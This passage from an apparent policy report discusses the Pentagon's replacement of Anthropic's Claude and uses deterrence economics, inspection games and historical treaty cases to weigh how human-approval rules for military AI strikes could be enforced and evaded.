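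The waivers show that a supplier still has bargaining power when the government cannot easily get its product elsewhere. The National Security Agency uses Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, and Breaking Defense reports that the memorandum allows a waiver for the model, even though the government had called Anthropic a security risk.

### Rival and open models

Replacing Claude took longer than the government had planned but does not seem to have been very hard. On 10 September, nine days after the removal deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, and that Maven had switched months earlier. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael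 had an incentive to praise the replacements, but the migration itself suggests that they were at least good enough. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report published in Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

Anthropic's refusal therefore kept its own model out of uses it considered unsafe, but did not stop the military from getting another model for them. That would require every capable supplier to refuse. Suppose there are four, and each has a 70% chance of refusing a particular use, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is only 24% (0.7⁴). In practice, their decisions are linked. Anthropic's blacklisting probably made the others less willing to refuse, while pressure from staff could make them more willing. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting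 Anthropic in the Washington case.

Michael concluded that the Pentagon should never again rely on one model. Buying from several suppliers protects the military if one falls behind or goes out of business. It also lets the Pentagon more quickly replace the next company that refuses, so the refusal will hurt the Pentagon less.

Open-weight models further weaken suppliers' position. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run a copy on their own computers. A licence may forbid military use, but the developer cannot monitor a copy on a classified network or take it back, and the user can retrain it to stop refusing requests. An open model may be good enough for a narrow job even if it is worse than the best commercial models at summarising intelligence.

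Attack drones may not need a language model, and the one that exploded in Zaporizhzhia carried only a cheap computer. The limits that makers of large language models set matter more for target lists and planning, where armies want a system that can read thousands of reports, than for the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight.

A refusal can still give courts and lawmakers time to get involved. More than seven months passed between Trump's order and the end of the Pentagon's use of Claude. Democratic senators introduced several bills on military AI in May and June, and the Senate committee put much of one into its draft defence bill. Liang attributes this interest to unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy, including the "any lawful use" order. If Congress did require a human decision before an attack, that requirement would limit what counts as "any lawful use",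 and the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing suppliers.

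## Whether detection and punishment deter

A rule deters only when whoever breaks it loses more than they gain. Anthropic, however, lost its military business because it insisted on a limit.

### Gain, chance and cost

The economist Gary Becker argued in "Crime and Punishment" (1968) that explaining crime takes no special theory of criminals, only the usual economic analysis of choice. On this view, someone breaks a rule when the gain, *G*, exceeds the chance of punishment, *p*, multiplied by what the punishment costs them, *S*:

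violate if *G* > *p* × *S*

For military AI, *S* is the accountability cost, which is whatever the violator loses: liberty, rank, contracts, allies or immunity from retaliation.

The chance *p* is the chance that somebody detects the violation, attributes it to the right person or state, and then imposes a penalty. Suppose the chances of these three steps are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the gain from the violation is 10, and the penalty is 50. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 50 = 2.5, which is less than the gain, so the violator expects to benefit. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real army.

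| | Detection | Attribution | Punishment | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Perfect detection | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Perfect detection and attribution | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Certain punishment once identified | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 12.5 |

Perfect detection would raise the expected penalty only to 5, which is still less than the violator gains. Adding perfect attribution would only make the penalty equal to the gain. Punishing every violator whom investigators identify would deter, even though three in four violators would escape. Of the chances of detection, attribution and punishment, the smallest has the most room to improve, and in the known American cases that is probably punishment. After the Kabul strike in 2021, the Pentagon knew who had fired, found no misconduct and disciplined nobody. Better sensors or logs would have led to discipline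 only if they had changed that finding.

Deterrence depends on how likely a violator thinks punishment is. If an army audits every approval in secret, the audits deter nobody until its officers find out about them.

### Certainty and severity

If a government halves the chance of punishment and doubles the penalty, the formula gives the same expected penalty. Rare, harsh penalties then seem cheaper, because writing a longer sentence into law costs less than paying investigators.

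Research on crime suggests that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reaches this conclusion in *Deterrence*. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work by the US Justice Department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

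That research concerns ordinary crime, where being caught usually has consequences of its own. An arrested burglar may spend a night in a cell, lose a job and have to explain the arrest to family, whatever a court later decides. An officer whose careless approval is discovered may face nothing worse than an interview. The finding therefore supports an army's use of frequent checks with modest penalties over rare courts martial, but it doesn't suggest that checks without consequences would deter much. The effect of severity is also hard to study when punishment is very unlikely, because doubling a penalty that almost nobody receives should change little.

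### When the inspector responds too

Becker's formula takes the chance of punishment as given. In practice, an auditor who finds nothing for a year will start spending time elsewhere, and officers will notice. The inspection game includes both sides' choices. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) describes it as widely used to model the deterrence of crime.

Suppose an auditor can replay the record of a target approval. Each replay lowers the auditor's payoff by *c*, and catching an officer who did not really check the target raises it by *B*. The officer gains *G* by skipping the check and loses *S* if the auditor replays the record. For now, assume every replay of a skipped check leads to punishment.

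If the auditor replays a share *r* of approvals, the officer is indifferent between checking and skipping when *r* × *S* = *G*. If officers skip a share *v* of checks, the auditor is indifferent between replaying and not replaying when *v* × *B* = *c*. This gives

inspection rate = *G*/*S*

violation rate = *c*/*B*

No other violation rate can be an equilibrium. If violations fell below *c*/*B*, replaying records would not be worth the effort, so the auditor would stop and officers would start skipping checks again. If violations rose above that, the auditor would replay every record and officers would stop skipping checks.

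| | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| *G* = 10, *S* = 50, *c* = 1, *B* = 5 | 20% | 20% |
| Penalty doubled (*S* = 100) | 10% | 20% |
| Inspection cost halved (*c* = 0.5) | 20% | 10% |

Doubling the penalty for skipping checks halves the number of inspections but does not change the violation rate. The heavier penalty deters officers at first, but the auditor then finds too few violations to justify the work and inspects less, until officers again benefit from skipping checks. Making inspections easier does reduce violations, because the auditor will keep inspecting even when violations are rare. For target approvals, this is a reason to prefer software that automatically flags reviews lasting only a few seconds to a longer list of offences.

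This result assumes that harsher penalties don't make each catch more valuable to the auditor. If they did, *B* would rise and violations would fall. The model also assumes that inspection leads to punishment. With the earlier chances of 0.5 for attribution and 0.2 for punishment, an officer caught skipping a check would expect to lose only 5, less than the gain of 10, and so would skip checks even if the auditor replayed every approval.

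The main exception is when the inspector can commit to an inspection rate in advance. *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* (Kilgour and Brams, 1992) compares two versions of an arms-control inspection game. When both sides chose at the same time, no equilibrium made compliance certain. When the inspector credibly announced a strategy first, the other side always complied, as long as an inspection was likely enough to detect a violation.

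In the example, the auditor could promise to replay 21% of approvals whatever happens. An officer who skipped a check would then face an expected penalty of 0.21 × 50 = 10.5, slightly more than the gain, so officers would stop skipping checks. Raising the penalty would also become useful again. If the budget covers replays of only 15% of approvals, a penalty of 50 gives an expected penalty of 7.5, which deters nobody, but raising it to 100 gives 15, which is enough to deter every officer.

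The army's promise to replay approvals is hard to keep, because the auditor would have to keep staffing replays that never catch anyone, and a busy commander would soon want those people back. A law that fixed the share of approvals outside auditors must replay, and funded the work separately, would be more believable than the promise.

Timing matters when inspections are scarce. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover, and an opponent who can count the inspections used. Suppose the inspector has one inspection to use in four months, and the opponent would lose as much by being caught violating the rule as it would gain by getting away with it. The inspector should inspect in the first month with a 20% chance. If the inspection hasn't happened yet, the chance should rise to 25% in the second month, 33% in the third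 and 100% in the last. When the inspector commits to this schedule, the opponent obeys the rule as long as an inspection remains. After the inspection, the opponent can violate the rule safely for the remaining months, so an inspection regime should avoid running out of inspections.

### Soldiers, commanders, companies and states

An officer reviewing targets gains little by skipping one check, perhaps saving ten minutes and avoiding an argument with an impatient commander. Even light auditing is effective because the officer faces that choice many times. If auditors replay a random 1% of approvals, an officer who approves 200 targets without checking them has an 87% chance of having at least one replayed (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Since each skipped check gains the officer so little, losing the reviewing job might be enough of a penalty.

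However, deterrence affects only what people choose to do. An officer who believes the software's label is correct has not decided to break a rule, so they would not think the threat of punishment applies to them. The pilots described earlier made about as many automation errors whether or not researchers held them accountable.

Commanders have more to gain, because faster approvals mean more strikes and sometimes fewer deaths among their own soldiers. The research on military inquiries suggested that commanders also influence whether anyone investigates. In the inspection game, this makes *B*, the benefit of catching a violation, very small, because a commander who exposes careless approvals in their own unit mostly embarrasses themselves. If that benefit is smaller than the effort of looking, nobody looks and everyone is free to violate. This is a strong argument for putting auditors outside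 the chain of command, where finding violations might help their careers.

A company might hide a weakness in its targeting software to keep a contract. It should be easier to deter than a soldier or a state, since it has money to lose, keeps records and will want to bid again. An inspector can make use of the company's wish to bid again. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) describe models in which a regulator inspects firms with bad records more often. A firm may then comply even in a year when complying costs more than the expected fine, because a good record means fewer inspections later.

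But the military is both the customer and the inspector. If it wants the software quickly, it has little reason to look for faults that would delay delivery. The company may also think it is riskier to be honest than to stay silent, having watched the government punish a supplier for the limits it set.

A state at war may gain so much from a violation that no realistic penalty outweighs it, especially if it thinks it would otherwise lose the war. No police force has power over it, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto measures against themselves or states they support. Its main fear is usually that its allies will object or its enemy will respond in kind.

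### Retaliation as punishment

The legal scholar Eric Posner summarises the logic of retaliation in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, a review of the political scientist's work. Governments obey the laws of war when the enemy's retaliation would hurt them more than the temporary advantage from a violation would help. A state may break a rule that puts it at a disadvantage, because it would be better off even if both sides ignored the rule.

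Whether a state benefits from cheating can depend on how quickly the enemy notices. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a war will last 12 months. A state that drops human approval gains 10 a month until the enemy finds out and does the same. From then on, the state is 2 a month worse off than if both had kept the rule. If the enemy notices after one month, the state gains 10 and loses 22. If the enemy takes five months, the state gains 50 and loses 14. Cheating leaves the state better off whenever the enemy takes more than two months to notice.

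An enemy might see within weeks that drones are attacking without radio signals, but it might never learn that officers have stopped reading target files. The threat of retaliation therefore does very little to protect the quality of human approval. The threat also doesn't help when a state would rather have no rule. Russia, whose drones lack a satellite network like Starlink, might prefer a war in which both sides use autonomous weapons to one in which neither does.

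*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009) tests how far retaliation works in twentieth-century wars. Morrow graded each side's compliance in eight areas of the law on four levels, from full compliance to none, then estimated how closely one side's conduct followed the other's. This link was 28% to 162% stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Full compliance was also more likely in those cases, though Morrow describes the deterrent effect as noticeable but not strong.

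Morrow (2007) found in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* that democracies that had ratified a treaty complied more than democracies that had not, but that ratification by itself made no difference for other states. Some of this may be selection, since a government that intends to break a treaty's rules has less reason to ratify it. Still, the estimates suggest that a treaty on autonomous weapons would constrain two warring states more if both had joined.

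Compliance differed more sharply between areas of law. States complied best with the bans on chemical and biological weapons, second worst with the rules on prisoners of war, and worst with the rules on treating civilians. Morrow explains this order by how easily individuals can break each rule. A soldier cannot use nerve gas unless a commander supplies it, while any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian. When individuals commit many violations, the enemy cannot tell whether their government is trying to stop them, and each side may mistake the other's retaliation for a new violation.

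A human-approval rule contains both kinds of obligation. Soldiers are unlikely to receive drones that choose their own targets unless commanders issue them, so a government can comply with that part of the rule if it wants to. Careful checking is more like the treatment of civilians, because any reviewer can neglect it on any shift. Morrow's ranking therefore suggests that states would comply better with a ban on a type of weapon than with a requirement to check carefully before approving.

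Compliance also varied with who decided to break the rule. When individuals committed the violations, their side still reached the second-highest level of compliance in about two-thirds of cases, but compliance fell to one of the two lowest levels in nearly three-fifths of cases where violations were state policy. Morrow adds that governments often fail to discipline soldiers, even though training and military justice could reduce their violations. Disciplining soldiers would not stop violations that are state policy.

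### The submarine rules of 1936

The closest historical parallel to a human-approval rule is the 1936 London protocol on submarine warfare, which also required a slow step before an attack. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only in suitable weather with land or another ship nearby. lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) lists 53 parties and shows that the protocol is still in force.

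To follow the rule, a submarine had to surface and stay near its target, where gunfire, ramming or aircraft could destroy it. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio. On 1 October 1939 it announced that it had ordered them to ram submarines if possible, according to the Nuremberg judgment reproduced by the history website PHDN. Germany moved to sinking ships without warning. In May 1940 Britain announced that it would sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

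These violations were fairly easy to detect and attribute. But retaliation did not restore the rule, because each navy found it useful to break the rule in its own submarine campaigns. The legal penalty was also weak. A transcript from Harvard's Nuremberg Trials Project records Karl Dönitz's defence counsel pointing out that the 1930 treaty had left out a 1922 proposal to make violations a crime.

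Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarine fleet, received ten years in prison, according to *Sinking the “Fellowship of the Sea”*, an article from the maritime security think tank CIMSEC. The tribunal acquitted him over attacks on armed British merchant ships but found that he had broken the protocol by ordering crews not to rescue survivors. Citing British and American conduct, it did not base any of his sentence on breaches of submarine law, so the last of the three chances, that of punishment, was zero for those breaches even on the defeated side.

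The defence had argued that a submarine's own safety came first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges answered that a commander who could not rescue the crew had to let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope" (PHDN). Similarly, a human-approval rule would require a drone commander under jamming to let a target go if no one could approve the strike.

Where the radio works, armies should find the approval rule easier to keep than navies found the submarine rule. Approving a strike may add ten seconds to an hour's flight, while rescuing a ship's crew could take hours and put the whole submarine at risk. In jammed areas the two rules are similarly hard to keep, but violations of the approval rule are harder to detect. Survivors of a drone strike cannot know whether anyone approved it, whereas survivors of a torpedoed ship could testify that the submarine had given no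 warning.

### Chemical attacks in Syria

Chemical attacks in Syria continued after inspectors found violations. In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which other countries had removed by mid-2014. Chlorine attacks began that year, while inspectors were still working in the country.

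In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed the Syrian government that October. In November, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The OPCW's members then created a new team that could name the culprit, but they did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

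In Syria, detection worked, and attribution worked until a powerful ally of the government blocked it. The harshest punishment came from outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, yet a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma a year later. The United States, Britain and France then struck again. No chemical attack on that scale followed. The second strikes may have deterred the government, but by then it had also retaken the area around Damascus and had less to gain from another attack.

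The Syrian case involves a weapon ban, so it resembles a human-approval rule less than the submarine protocol does. A state that quietly dropped human approval would also be less likely to be detected than Syria was, and other states would probably be similarly reluctant to punish it. However, Syria was an exception to the best-observed rule in Morrow's data. Most armies have gone without chemical weapons, partly because gas gives them little that explosives do not, but they have much more reason to want drones that can attack through jamming.

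### The landmine ban

States can also escape a rule lawfully by withdrawing from the treaty that imposes it. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations, but members can withdraw on six months' notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

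All five withdrawing states cited the growing military danger from Russia, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025). They had joined the treaty in a calmer period, the Baltic states in 2003–2005 and Finland and Poland in 2012 (Delval and Rogers 2026, *Legality and Reality*). Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led them to see more benefit in mines. An article on ReliefWeb argues that the withdrawals did more to signal resolve than to strengthen their defences. But Finland's planned purchase, which Overton (2026) criticises in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, is large enough to suggest that Finland expects to use the mines.

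Better detection would not have deterred states that told the United Nations what they were doing. The penalty was also slight, as the remaining members expressed "regret" at their December 2025 meeting.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a state withdraw while it is fighting a war. It declared the treaty suspended instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, but they had no way to make Ukraine comply. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that monitors found Ukraine had used mines.

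The ban has still achieved a great deal. It has 162 members, and Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. The stigma also influenced some states outside the treaty. The United States never joined, but it used such mines only once in the years that followed, in Afghanistan in 2002. The stigma restrained the United States without inspectors or penalties until December 2025, when, Abramson reports, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed the restrictions with a single memo.

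Landmines resemble the autonomous weapons that the Red Cross wants to ban, since both attack when a sensor detects a person. The comparison with human approval requirements is looser, because those regulate how an army makes decisions. The lesson about exits applies to both bans and approval requirements. If a treaty on autonomous weapons allowed states to leave after six months, a frightened state could withdraw in about the time it takes to order the drones. A longer notice period would give neighbours more warning, but some governments would then refuse to join. A national rule can be even easier to escape, since a body like the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

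### What stricter enforcement can make worse

People who fear punishment may obey a rule, or they may look for an easier way to avoid the penalty. Under a human-approval rule, the easiest way is often a token approval. Suppose a proper check is a burden of 8 to an officer in time and trouble. On the same scale, skipping the approval has an expected penalty of 1, and clicking "approve" without reading has an expected penalty of 2. The officer skips the approval. If the army makes the penalty for missing approvals ten times as heavy, the expected penalty for skipping rises to 10, and the officer starts clicking without reading. Every strike then has an approval on file, but no more targets are checked than before.

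A minimum review time can also be cheated, because an officer can open a file and let the time pass without reading it. Testing reviewers with known false targets is harder to cheat, because the officer has to work out which targets are false and reject them.

Heavier penalties also make concealment more worthwhile. Suppose a unit can doctor its records, with effort equivalent to a penalty of 3, and so cut its chance of punishment from 20% to 5%. If the penalty for a violation is 10, doctoring saves only 1.5 in expected punishment, so the unit doesn't bother. If the penalty is 50, doctoring saves 7.5. The unit's expected loss, including the effort, is then 5.5 instead of the 10 that the rule's drafters intended, so a violation worth 8 to the unit would still be worthwhile.

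Some armies and companies will switch to whatever the rule exempts. A developer who wants to avoid the Pentagon's senior review can add an approval button and sell the same program as decision support. A commander might turn to unguided artillery because no one requires sensor logs for it, which would put civilians near the target at greater risk. Enforcement based on the harm a strike causes, whatever the weapon, would make this kind of evasion harder.

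Punishment can also distort the figures that an army uses to judge its safety. Suppose units have 100 near misses a year and report 60 of them. After the army announces severe penalties, crews take more care and near misses fall to 80, but frightened officers report only 20. Reported near misses have fallen by two-thirds, while the actual number has fallen by a fifth. Engineers also lose 40 reports that might have shown them why a weapon's seeker mistakes ambulances for troop carriers.

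Leniency for mistakes that crews report promptly would limit this damage. The army would still need to estimate near misses from a random sample of replayed strikes, because a drop in reports could mean either that crews have become more careful or that they are reporting less.
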